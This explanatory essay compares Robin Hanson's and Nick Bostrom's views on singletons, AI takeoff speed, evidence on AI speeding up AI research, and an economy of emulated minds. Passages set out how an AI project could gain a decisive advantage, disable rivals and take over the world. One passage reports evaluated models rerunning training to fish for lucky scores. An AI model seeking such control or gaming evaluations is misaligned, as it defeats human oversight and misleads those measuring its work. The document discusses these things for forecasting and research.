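# Robin Hanson's Disagreements with Nick Bostrom on Singletons, AI Takeoff and Emulated Minds

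## What the two disagree about, and the terms they use

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and directed it until it closed in 2024. Both have written for more than twenty years about what will happen once machines can do most human mental work, and both think the change could be as large as the arrival of farming or industry. They disagree about who would hold power afterwards. Bostrom thinks a single agent could well end up in charge, and that a good one would solve problems that competing agents cannot. Hanson expects a crowded, competitive world and distrusts proposals to put anyone in charge of it.

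Bostrom introduced the idea of a single ruling agent in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a seven-page note that a philosophy journal printed in 2006. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he explained how a machine might become such an agent and why this could go badly. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he considered the happier case, in which the machines are safe and people must find something to live for once nobody needs their labour.

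Hanson came to the subject through growth economics. His early paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy in which computers first raise human wages by making the remaining human jobs more valuable, then lower wages by taking over those jobs. In 2008 he debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether one AI could suddenly overtake everyone else. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts a society of copied human minds.

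### Singletons

Bostrom borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member, to describe a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Among other things, this agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

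Bostrom's definition of a singleton rules out rivals, so a government of the whole Earth would not count if independent space colonies lay within reach. It otherwise allows many forms, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or one superintelligent machine that nobody else could threaten or thwart. Even a moral code could qualify. Suppose its followers must favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted it and can check on one another easily enough, outsiders benefit from joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is also detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton, even though no central authority gives orders.

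A singleton does not have to run people's lives. It could contain many kinds of agents pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, while its inhabitants hardly noticed it. Objections to world bureaucracy therefore don't apply to many of the arrangements Bostrom has in mind. The term is so broad that we can infer very little from it alone about what life under a singleton would be like. In Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off.

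The *singleton hypothesis* is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called this an open question but thought it "more likely true than not". He gave several reasons, some stronger than others.

One of Bostrom's arguments is historical. People have lived in ever larger units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states, and now also in regional alliances and international bodies. Bostrom extrapolates this trend to a single unit. But the larger units have had rivals at every stage so far, so the trend contains no example of the last rival disappearing.

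Bostrom also thought that better surveillance (with reliable lie detection), mind control, faster communication and AI could all help a central agency form, and could later let it suppress challengers well enough to last indefinitely. He granted that cryptography works against singletons, at least those that depend on strong central control. He also thought that popular support for a singleton might grow if coordination problems became more pressing, especially after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, though neither came close to having the two powers that define a singleton.

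Hanson has argued hardest over the remaining route, in which an agency with a decisive lead in AI, or in molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing by placing individual molecules), could use its superiority to stop anyone else from catching up. Only this route requires one competitor to pull far ahead of the rest, and the hypothesis sets no date. Even if Hanson is entirely right that no AI project will outpace the rest of the world, a singleton might still arrive centuries later by treaty or slow consolidation.

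### Takeoff and the debate of 2008

*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to far greater intelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoff, lists his three speeds: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). A moderate takeoff would be one in which a machine matched an ordinary researcher in January and far surpassed all researchers together by December. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, but he didn't rule out a slow one.

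The speed of a takeoff does not alone determine who benefits, since the whole world might take off together. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question from June to December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book.

Early in the debate, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. Some tools help to improve other tools, and occasionally a set of them improves together unusually fast. UberTool picks such a set, spends millions on repeated rounds of improvement, and keeps the main results to itself. It emerges only when its costs have fallen so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers what would persuade them, as venture capitalists, that the plan had even a tiny chance. If an AI project replaces the tool company, the result is a *local explosion*, or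 "foom" in the slang of the debate, which is a takeoff inside one project that starts with a tiny share of world resources and soon outgrows everyone else.

The nearest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and he then led a skilled team that worked on this. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. He had predicted much of the future correctly, but his tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

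Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He thought the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement, and that this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. His reply is fair, since a team with better software still thinks with the same brains, whereas an AI might redesign the system that does its thinking. But it does not show that such redesign would be quick, or that one project would keep the gains to itself.

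Hanson also listed conditions, which can be checked against actual industries, that make a winner's lead larger or smaller. A lead tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial design choices and when legal barriers stop competitors from sharing. It tends to be small when information leaks, when competitors use common standards, and when firms buy inputs from one another. As he reads history, our form of life wiped out every trace of its earliest rivals, while farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

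The two debated again in person in 2011, at an event held by the trading firm Jane Street. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, gives the motion as the claim that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, first movers in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world". The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson attributed the swing to the usual advantage of contrarians. The motion does not require a singleton, since first movers could take a far larger share than the first industrial nations did and still have powerful rivals.

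Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the competition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

History has no clear case on a world scale. Readers discussing Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another guide from the same reading group, argued over a regional one, the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. In each conquest, a few hundred men overthrew a state of millions. Sceptics objected that the Spanish owed much of their success to European diseases and to the many local rebels who joined them. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reader, replied some years later that an AI could find allies too,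 perhaps as adviser to one side in a human war. If he is right, the conquests are still a relevant example, but they no longer show a small group winning by its own strength.

### Ems and multipolar outcomes

An *em*, short for brain emulation, is software that reproduces the signal processing of a particular human brain and so behaves like that person. In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compared the idea to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer could watch the program, guess how it works and write a new version, which resembles conventional AI. Or the programmer could write an emulator that lets the old program run unchanged on the new machine, which resembles an em. Engineers could make an em without a theory of how the mind works, but they would need a scan detailed enough to show each part of each neuron,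 a model of how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and a computer fast enough to run the full emulation.

Ems matter economically because they can be copied. If one em is trained as a lawyer, copying it a million times produces a million trained lawyers. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson guessed that the first em might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

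Hanson's em society is a *multipolar outcome*, a future in which several powers or many agents compete and none controls the rest. Today's world of rival states is also multipolar. *Superintelligence 17*, the reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter on such futures, describes Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that they are the more likely kind. An em society could still become a singleton under Bostrom's definition if the competing ems all came to obey one self-enforcing code that coordinated their behaviour.

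### Common ground and open disputes

Bostrom and Hanson both think that machines will probably surpass people at most mental work, and that the economy might then grow far faster than it does now. For the second point, Bostrom used Hanson's figures. Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and gathering and every 909 years under farming, and that it doubles every 6.3 years under pure industrial growth. Growth therefore sped up about 246 times with the move to farming and about 144 times with the move to industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks.

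Hanson trusts this calculation more than Bostrom does. In the IEEE Spectrum essay, Hanson granted that the pattern might fail but thought it foolish to ignore. Bostrom put little weight on it and based his case for an intelligence explosion on what machines could do once they designed better machines. Hanson usually starts from how economies have behaved, while Bostrom starts from what a new kind of agent could do, and this difference recurs in much of what follows.

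Both also think ems are possible, and both think unregulated competition can do harm. Bostrom's singleton note cites a 1998 model by Hanson in which rival colonists, with no singleton to restrain them, use up the resources of space in their race to spread. The two also largely agree about wages. Bostrom expects that, with cheap machine substitutes and little regulation, human pay would fall to the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what keeps a person alive, while the owners of capital grew very rich. Hanson reached much the same conclusion in 2008, adding that a small part of that wealth should let humans live comfortably.

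Hanson and Bostrom disagree about whether a single project could outpace the rest of the world. Bostrom thinks it could, but Hanson, reviewing *Superintelligence*, could not see how one small team would innovate faster than everyone else combined. They also disagree about what life would be like in a competitive world of digital minds. Hanson expects emulated minds, or "ems", to work most of the time for near-subsistence wages and mostly to find their lives good, whereas Bostrom fears that selection among competitors could have dreadful results.

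The remaining dispute is whether central control is worth its risks, and Hanson objects partly to which risks Bostrom examines. Hanson began a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, with "I'm a big fan of Nick Bostrom" and ranked him far above almost all other analysts of the future. The post discusses Bostrom's paper of the same title, about the possibility that some future technology will almost certainly destroy civilisation unless policing and global governance become much stronger. Bostrom said almost nothing in the paper about the dangers of such governance, partly because he thought they were already well known. Hanson answered that anyone looking for new reasons to want more government in the future should look equally hard for new ways it could go wrong.

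## Whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world

### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the growth of a machine's intelligence with a simple ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is the system's resistance to improvement, which is high when a lot of skilled work produces only a small gain. Neither has agreed units, and Bostrom calls the formula merely qualitative, but it still shows that a takeoff could be fast either because the system becomes easier to improve or because much more work goes into improving it.

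Bostrom gave several reasons why the work might get easier near human level. A project could buy many more computers for software that already worked. The machine could read the internet and quickly absorb what people had written. Or progress might depend on one missing insight, and the machine would leap past human level once somebody found it. Katja Grace, who wrote the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, doubted the first two. She expected developers to use any cheap hardware and ready-made text on the way to human level, leaving little of either to exploit afterwards. Developers have since done much as she expected, using very large clusters of chips to train language models on huge amounts of internet text.

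The argument therefore depends mostly on optimization power. At first this comes from the project's staff and the outside research they can use. Later the machine contributes too. Bostrom calls the point where it contributes more than everyone else combined the *crossover*. After that, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one.

Most tools are far from this point, as Grace showed with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast.

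Bostrom worked through an example of what happens after the crossover. People supply a constant effort *c*, and the machine's intelligence *I* doubles every 18 months. For constant effort to produce steady doubling, recalcitrance must be falling in proportion to 1/*I*. At the crossover, Bostrom adds the machine's own effort, which he sets equal to *I*:

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and growth becomes infinite at 18 months, though it would hit physical limits first. Under the equation, the machine reaches ten times its crossover level after about 15.5 months and a thousand times that level 2.5 months later, so a takeoff that lasts more than a year can still end very abruptly.

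### From a lead to world domination

Bostrom judged how far ahead of its rivals a leading project might be by looking at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The gap between the leader and its nearest follower ranged from about one month, for human spaceflight, to about 60 months, for missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads. With gaps like these, two projects would almost never go through a takeoff at the same time if it lasted days, but several would if it lasted decades. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible in a moderate takeoff.

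In Bostrom's example of a moderate takeoff, one project has a six-month lead over its rival. Each project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, so the leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover. He thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to disable the other project.

He accepted that imitation, taxation and antitrust law hold leaders back. But he argued that a project far enough behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, like a racing cyclist who has dropped too far back to shelter from the wind. An AI might also keep secrets better than a company can, because its parts need not have interests of their own and no disgruntled employee could sell its secrets.

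A project with a decisive advantage would still have to use it to take control of the world. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it that way. Bostrom thought, however, that an AI might lack the caution and moral limits that restrain governments.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a 2014 Overcoming Bias post, *I Still Don't Get Foom*. He found a local explosion implausible. In that scenario, a small project's machine usually loses to one human with ordinary tools, but within weeks it takes over the world.

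Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean average ability across many mental tasks, which brains perform by combining many specialised modules. Computers also combine modules, and programmers have built up libraries of them slowly. A system that innovates well across many fields probably needs thousands of good modules, so a much better innovator needs thousands of much better ones. Hanson thought improving that many modules would take far more innovation than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

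Hanson doubted that a better overall design would let one project pull far ahead. In nine years as an AI researcher, ending in about 1994, he had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another, and getting many details right had mattered more. He also thought that most software progress followed cheaper hardware, because good ideas had to wait until computers could run them. He did not expect a small team to gain much by specialising in innovation itself, since it would have to get better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning to learn much better in general.

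Hanson granted that better software helps people write better software. But it also helps people outside the project, and the project gains on them only if the effect is much stronger inside it. A project could keep its improvements secret, but it would then give up the income from selling them, which it needs to grow.

Hanson compared Bostrom's scenario to how someone in the year 1000 might imagine "industry" after hearing that it was coming and would involve iron and coal. They might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it in the town square while everyone bows. Real industry needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people in thousands of places. Hanson expected superintelligence to be similarly spread out, though he allowed that the first working emulated minds might bring a sudden gain.

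In a note added that November, Hanson complained that Bostrom never argues for a local explosion and just assumes that readers find it likely enough to study. This is only partly fair, since Bostrom does argue that a takeoff would probably take years at most, and he gives reasons why a lead might grow. But the book gives no good reason to expect one project to improve faster than everyone else combined. The crossover does not provide one, because it compares a machine's own contribution with the outside work that goes into *that machine*, so ten rival machines could all pass it in the same year. Grace similarly objected that promising projects attract more effort all the time without coming to rival the whole world in producing what they need.

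### Does the review also apply to a slower takeoff?

Hanson's review argues against a takeoff lasting weeks, but Bostrom's moderate takeoff can last years. A project with, say, 1/10,000 of the world's capacity to innovate would need about 13 doublings to match the world, even if the rest of the world stood still. It would have to double every 2.3 days to do this in a month, or about every eight weeks to do it in two years. The slower rate is much less extreme but still extraordinary, so most of Hanson's objection still applies over the longer timescale.

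The objection weakens much more if the project starts large. A project with a tenth of the world's capacity needs just over three doublings, which over two years means one every seven months. Hanson's blacksmith is a poor comparison for such a project, which is already a sizeable part of the industry. Bostrom left open whether the winner would be a lone programmer or a huge research programme, so his argument does not depend on the tiny start that Hanson attacks.

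In a second illustration, two projects follow the same path, one ahead of the other by time *L*. If capability doubles every *D*, the leader is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the other.

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a three-month lead | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nine months | 1.26 times | 1.6 times |
| Three months | 2 times | 4 times |
| One month | 8 times | 64 times |
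| One week | about 8,000 times | about 67 million times |

A gap of a few months between rivals is therefore weak evidence that they will stay close in capability once progress speeds up. But the calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing extra from the leader as the gap widens. Hanson expects followers to narrow the gap by copying, buying and hiring.

### Hanson's forecasts and what happened

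In the 2014 review, Hanson wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still thought that human-level AI was at least a century away and that the AI boom of the time looked much like earlier ones.

This forecast of centuries now looks far too long, even though AI models still fall short in ordinary jobs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that leading models can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026. Bostrom writes on his website that superintelligence is "presumably not very far off". In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six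 models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

Hanson could be wrong about the date and still be right that no project will get far ahead of the others. In *What are reasonable AI fears?*, Hanson (2023) calls three kinds of technology rare: those that advance in very large jumps, those that improve abilities broadly, and powerful ones that a single project keeps secret for long. A local explosion would seem to need a technology that is all three, and the evidence so far differs for each.

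AI has clearly improved across a broad range of tasks. The same general-purpose model can write programs, discuss contracts and prove theorems, and its developers did not build a separate module for each. A trained network may well contain specialised parts, as Hanson would expect, but one training process can improve many of them at once. This makes his claim that a project would have to improve thousands of modules one by one much weaker.

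The evidence on large jumps is mixed. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, an average gain of a little over 4% each. METR estimated that each 1% took about 16 hours of human work, and contributors told it that most of their time went into ideas that failed. This closely matches Hanson's picture of innovation. But some steps were much larger. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that a new training method called Muon cut training time by 21%, equivalent to about five average steps.

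Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a stronger counterexample. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tracked four capability measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by these models. Hanson had not expected one broad change of method to matter so much. But the method did not stay with one company. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a rival model and the method behind it the following January.

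That episode is also evidence against long secrecy. So far no project has come close to leaving all the others behind. Rival laboratories remain months apart, as do the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The two models in Hong's title come from different companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

As Hanson expected, the companies also sell access to their models, and they need the money. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. More revenue pays for more computing power. But a company can sell a model's answers without revealing how it trained the model, so secrecy is less of a disadvantage than Hanson supposed. It can also keep its strongest models for its own researchers.

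### AI that speeds up AI research

If a project's internal model makes its researchers much faster, the feedback might be stronger inside the project than outside it. Hanson doubted that anyone could meet this condition. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

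The main measurement was a combined score across many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

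Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is accurate, the company has useful knowledge that its rivals lack.

METR's figures can also be used to estimate how close Anthropic is to Bostrom's crossover. If progress now runs at 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI supplies nearly two fifths of current progress, while crossover requires more than half. This estimate is only rough, because people and machines make each other more productive and their contributions cannot be cleanly separated. But Anthropic's position is already very different from Google's in Grace's example.

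Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026) estimated how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI capability grows through more computing power and better methods. If better methods supplied half of the earlier progress, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery without extra computing power takes nine times as much work. After allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra arrived at a speed-up of about ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

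If Cotra is right, a tenfold gain in research labour has produced only a twofold gain in progress. The shortage of computing power matters to Hanson's case because chips come from a worldwide industry that no AI company controls. But the speed-up could compound as better models make researchers even faster, and Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

Whether AI's improvements to itself compound depends on how quickly ideas run out. The research group Forethought has modelled a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves itself without needing more chips. In the model, *r* is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of total research effort to date. If AI does all the research, and doubling software's efficiency doubles the rate of research, each doubling takes less time than the last when *r* is above 1 and more time when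 it is below 1. A high value would support Bostrom's view of takeoff speed, but several companies with similar models and chips could go through such an explosion together.

AI does not yet do all the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after a correction for slower training, apparently by adapting existing methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by chance, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

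Newer models that had probably seen the human method still failed to match it fully. Owen and Bye compared the models with only one human discovery, and they stress that recent models do far better than those from a year earlier. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar result from two case studies, in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents completed the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the research.

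These failures are compatible with METR's estimate, because a team may still move much faster when people choose the ideas and check the results while AI writes the code and runs the experiments. But the project then depends on its human researchers, whom competitors can hire.

METR studied only Anthropic, so its report cannot show whether the company is pulling away from its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. The difference could reflect a growing lead for Anthropic, but METR said that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks. Outsiders are getting better tools as well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that publicly available models are quickly getting better at skills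 useful for AI research. Anthropic's rivals also have unreleased models, and comparable measurements inside those companies would show whether they are speeding up as much.

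## Hanson's economy of emulated minds and Bostrom's objections

### What Hanson assumes

Hanson expected brain emulations to take over most human work before conventional AI could. In *The Age of Em*, he assumes that the scans, cell models and cheap hardware needed for emulation will all exist within about a century. He then applies standard results from physics, economics and other fields to work out what a world with emulations would be like, usually assuming competitive markets and little regulation.

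The rest of Hanson's scenario depends on two more assumptions. The first is that engineers can copy an em and run it faster or slower, but brains are too complex for anyone to usefully redesign one beyond a limited set of tweaks, so ems remain recognisably human. The second is that conventional AI is still less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, so there is still demand for ems as workers.

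Hanson made a modest claim for the scenario when he told Horgan that a future with at least a 1% chance of happening deserves its own book, and that this one qualifies. In *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes a bolder estimate from Hanson's book, where Hanson expected his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions held, and to at least 10% overall.

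### How copying lowers wages

When accountants are scarce today, their pay rises, and new ones take years to train. A firm that employs an em accountant can copy it.

Suppose that hardware, energy and cooling for one em cost $5,000 a year, while a year of accounting work sells for $100,000. A firm that rents the hardware and runs one more copy makes $95,000, so firms keep copying. Each copy adds to the supply of accounting and lowers its price, until the price nears $5,000 and copying is no longer profitable. Training costs barely slow the fall, because if the first accountant costs $1 million to train, spreading that over a million copies adds only $1 to the cost of each. A human who needs $25,000 a year to live cannot compete, however skilled. If the hardware then becomes twice as cheap to run, wages halve too.

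Even if 999 people in a thousand refuse to be copied on these terms, copies of the one who agrees can fill every job. Hanson estimated that wages would fall almost everywhere once about 1,000 scanned people were competing for jobs and engineers had found about 1,000 useful tweaks. Nearly all pay would then be within a factor of four of an em's running costs, or at most $20,000 in this example. A worldwide limit on copying could prevent this, but Hanson thought it would require strong surveillance, which would be hard to manage.

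### Growth, speed and copy clans

Factories today can quickly make machines but not workers. In the em economy they can make both, so growth depends mainly on how fast factories can reproduce themselves. Hanson based one estimate of the economy's doubling time on a 3D printer that could print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. His other estimate, based on earlier jumps in growth rates, was between a week and a month. For the rest of the book he assumed that the economy doubles every month.

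Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, called this the book's "single craziest claim" in a review for Econlib. He expected zoning laws, scarce natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks to slow growth, and would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson replied that standard growth models allow far faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers, and pointed again to the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry.

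The printer calculation leaves out the mines, power stations and permits that a real factory needs, so a doubling time of one month looks more like a best case than a central estimate. But Hanson's argument can hold even if that figure is far off. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, according to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. If ems doubled it every year instead of every month, growth would still be about fifteen times as fast as it is now.

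The typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, so it finishes a twelve-hour working day in 43 seconds and experiences a calendar month as 83 years. At that speed, it sees the economy grow by less than 1% a year. Hanson expected the era to last only a year or two by human clocks, which is one or two thousand years for a typical em. He did not try to predict what would replace it.

Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive *clans*, each made up of all the copies of one original human. Hanson told Horgan that most ems would be copies of a few hundred people. Clan members trust one another more than relatives do today, so Hanson expected clans to borrow money, accept legal liability and bargain politically as units.

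Many copies would exist only briefly. Hanson cites research suggesting that mental fatigue cuts a worker's performance by about 0.1% a minute, while rest restores about 1% a minute. An employer could let a tired em rest, or end that copy and start a fresh one. Hanson uses the term *spur* for a copy that starts at the beginning of the workday and ends or retires by the end of it. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever they learn on the job is lost, so they suit tasks that don't need to be remembered afterward. In Alexander's example, a hospital saves a copy of a surgeon's mind after one good night's sleep and starts it again whenever the current copy gets tired.

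Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a spur as something they had chosen not to remember, rather than as a death. Ems who felt otherwise would get less spur work and so have fewer copies.

### What happens to humans

Humans could no longer earn wages, but they would begin the era owning everything. If the economy doubles every month, an asset that keeps pace grows 4,096-fold in a year, turning $10,000 into about $41 million. An asset that doubles only every two months grows 64-fold, to $640,000. Its owner is much richer than before, but their share of the world's wealth is 64 times smaller. Hanson expects the total wealth of humans as a group to rise quickly while their share of the world's wealth falls.

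People without assets would not benefit from this. Those who live on wages would lose their income almost at once and then depend on relatives, charity or the state. Others might own assets that lose their value, such as a business whose customers all lived on wages. Hanson advises people to diversify before ems arrive, so that they don't rely only on their own labour.

Owners also need the law to keep protecting them. Hanson hopes ems would treat humans as we treat retired people. We rarely kill or rob retirees, partly because doing so would threaten legal and financial systems everyone relies on. Retired ems, who could run very slowly to save money, would need the same protection.

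Caplan answered that this arrangement would have to last a very long time. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the risk per human year would be about 40%. That requires about a hundred generations per human year. At the typical em speed, there would be about 33 generations of thirty subjective years each, and the risk would be about 15%. The 0.5% is only an illustration, but Caplan is right that a promise ems keep for centuries of their own time might protect humans for only a few months.

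### Bostrom's objections

Bostrom accepts much of this economics. In the chapter of *Superintelligence* on multipolar outcomes, he adds that population growth could keep digital minds poor. *Superintelligence 17* explains that if every new mind received resources from a common pool, the minds most inclined to copy themselves would multiply until little was left for each. Requiring parents to provide for their own copies would avoid this particular problem.

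Bostrom is much less hopeful about the lives that would result. *Superintelligence 18*, the reading group's guide to the middle of the chapter, covers his worry that digital workers might be much like slaves, and that employers might select minds that like living that way. In the discussion under the guide, Hanson replied that low pay is very different from slavery. He argued that most people in history were poor without being slaves, and that poor ems would be free of hunger, cold and sickness.

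Bostrom also considered a later stage, in which digital minds could hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software, keeping only what helped them earn a living. If consciousness did not help them do so, competition might eventually remove it. The result would be a rich and advanced civilisation with nobody to enjoy it. Alexander's essay *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014) takes its title from Bostrom's phrase for this, "A Disneyland with no children".

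Hanson's assumption that nobody can redesign a brain rules this out for a while, and he expects the most deeply rooted human traits to last longest. But he describes a year or two of calendar time, while Bostrom asks where competition eventually leads. They could both be right if a society of recognisable people comes first and the empty one later.

Bostrom also thought that a multipolar world might not stay multipolar. Ems could research AI at great speed, and superintelligent AI would bring a second transition. One project might then gain a decisive strategic advantage, even if none had done so in the first transition. Large groups of copies with the same goals might also avoid the internal conflicts that limit firms and states. Parts of Hanson's account support this. He expects clans to be unusually united, and thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems, since a ruler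 could think faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with short-lived copies of trusted people. Hanson still doubts that one AI project would suddenly take over, and expects the em economy to double many times before human-level AI appears.

Hanson concedes that ems could bring a sudden gain. Most technologies are useful before they are finished, but an emulation that almost works is of little use to an employer. How sudden the gain would be depends on which of the three necessary technologies comes last. If cheap computers come last, the cost of an em will fall gradually and visibly. If cell models come last, the scans and hardware will already exist, and the first team to get the models right could start copying workers with little warning. Hanson recommends speeding up research on cell models to make this less likely. The first cities to host ems would have an advantage in any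 case, though he does not claim that it would let them rule the world.

### Would the ems have good lives?

Hanson thinks most ems would be glad to exist. They would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings and would mostly descend from people who enjoy hard work. Productive people also tend to be happier. He thinks the em world does well by the utilitarian test of how many creatures find their lives worth living.

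Alexander doubted that the workers would stay human enough for this to apply. An employer could give ems the equivalent of a stimulant in only the brain regions that needed it, without bodily side effects, and could directly control their sense of reward. Researchers could test such changes on thousands of identical copies and restore any that went wrong. Alexander expected this to produce workers who could think only about the task in front of them.

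In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that this underrates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Breaks raise productivity even among motivated workers, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and people who build good relationships often do better than those who focus only on the task. He also pointed out that many of the people we most admire are workaholics. But he offered no long-term assurances, and his reply applies best to the early em era, because the more tweaks engineers discover, the less we can infer from what makes an unmodified human productive.

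Caplan expected employers to copy the most docile workers they could find. He also expected the law to let them treat ems as slaves, because few people would regard an em as human. Employers could then threaten ems with pain. When Hanson said that modern employers rarely find pain useful, Caplan replied that modern workers can quit, while Stalin's nuclear scientists could not and were well motivated by fear.

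Hanson answered that slavery would bring owners little profit, since a free em already works for about what it costs to run. The first scans would also destroy the original brain, so the first people scanned would either have to trust others to treat them well or be killed against their will. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he added that no productivity research he had read found robot-like workers or tortured slaves to be the best at modern jobs. Later, in *The Future of Slavery*, he reviewed the research on slavery and found no data on whether docile slaves were worth more.

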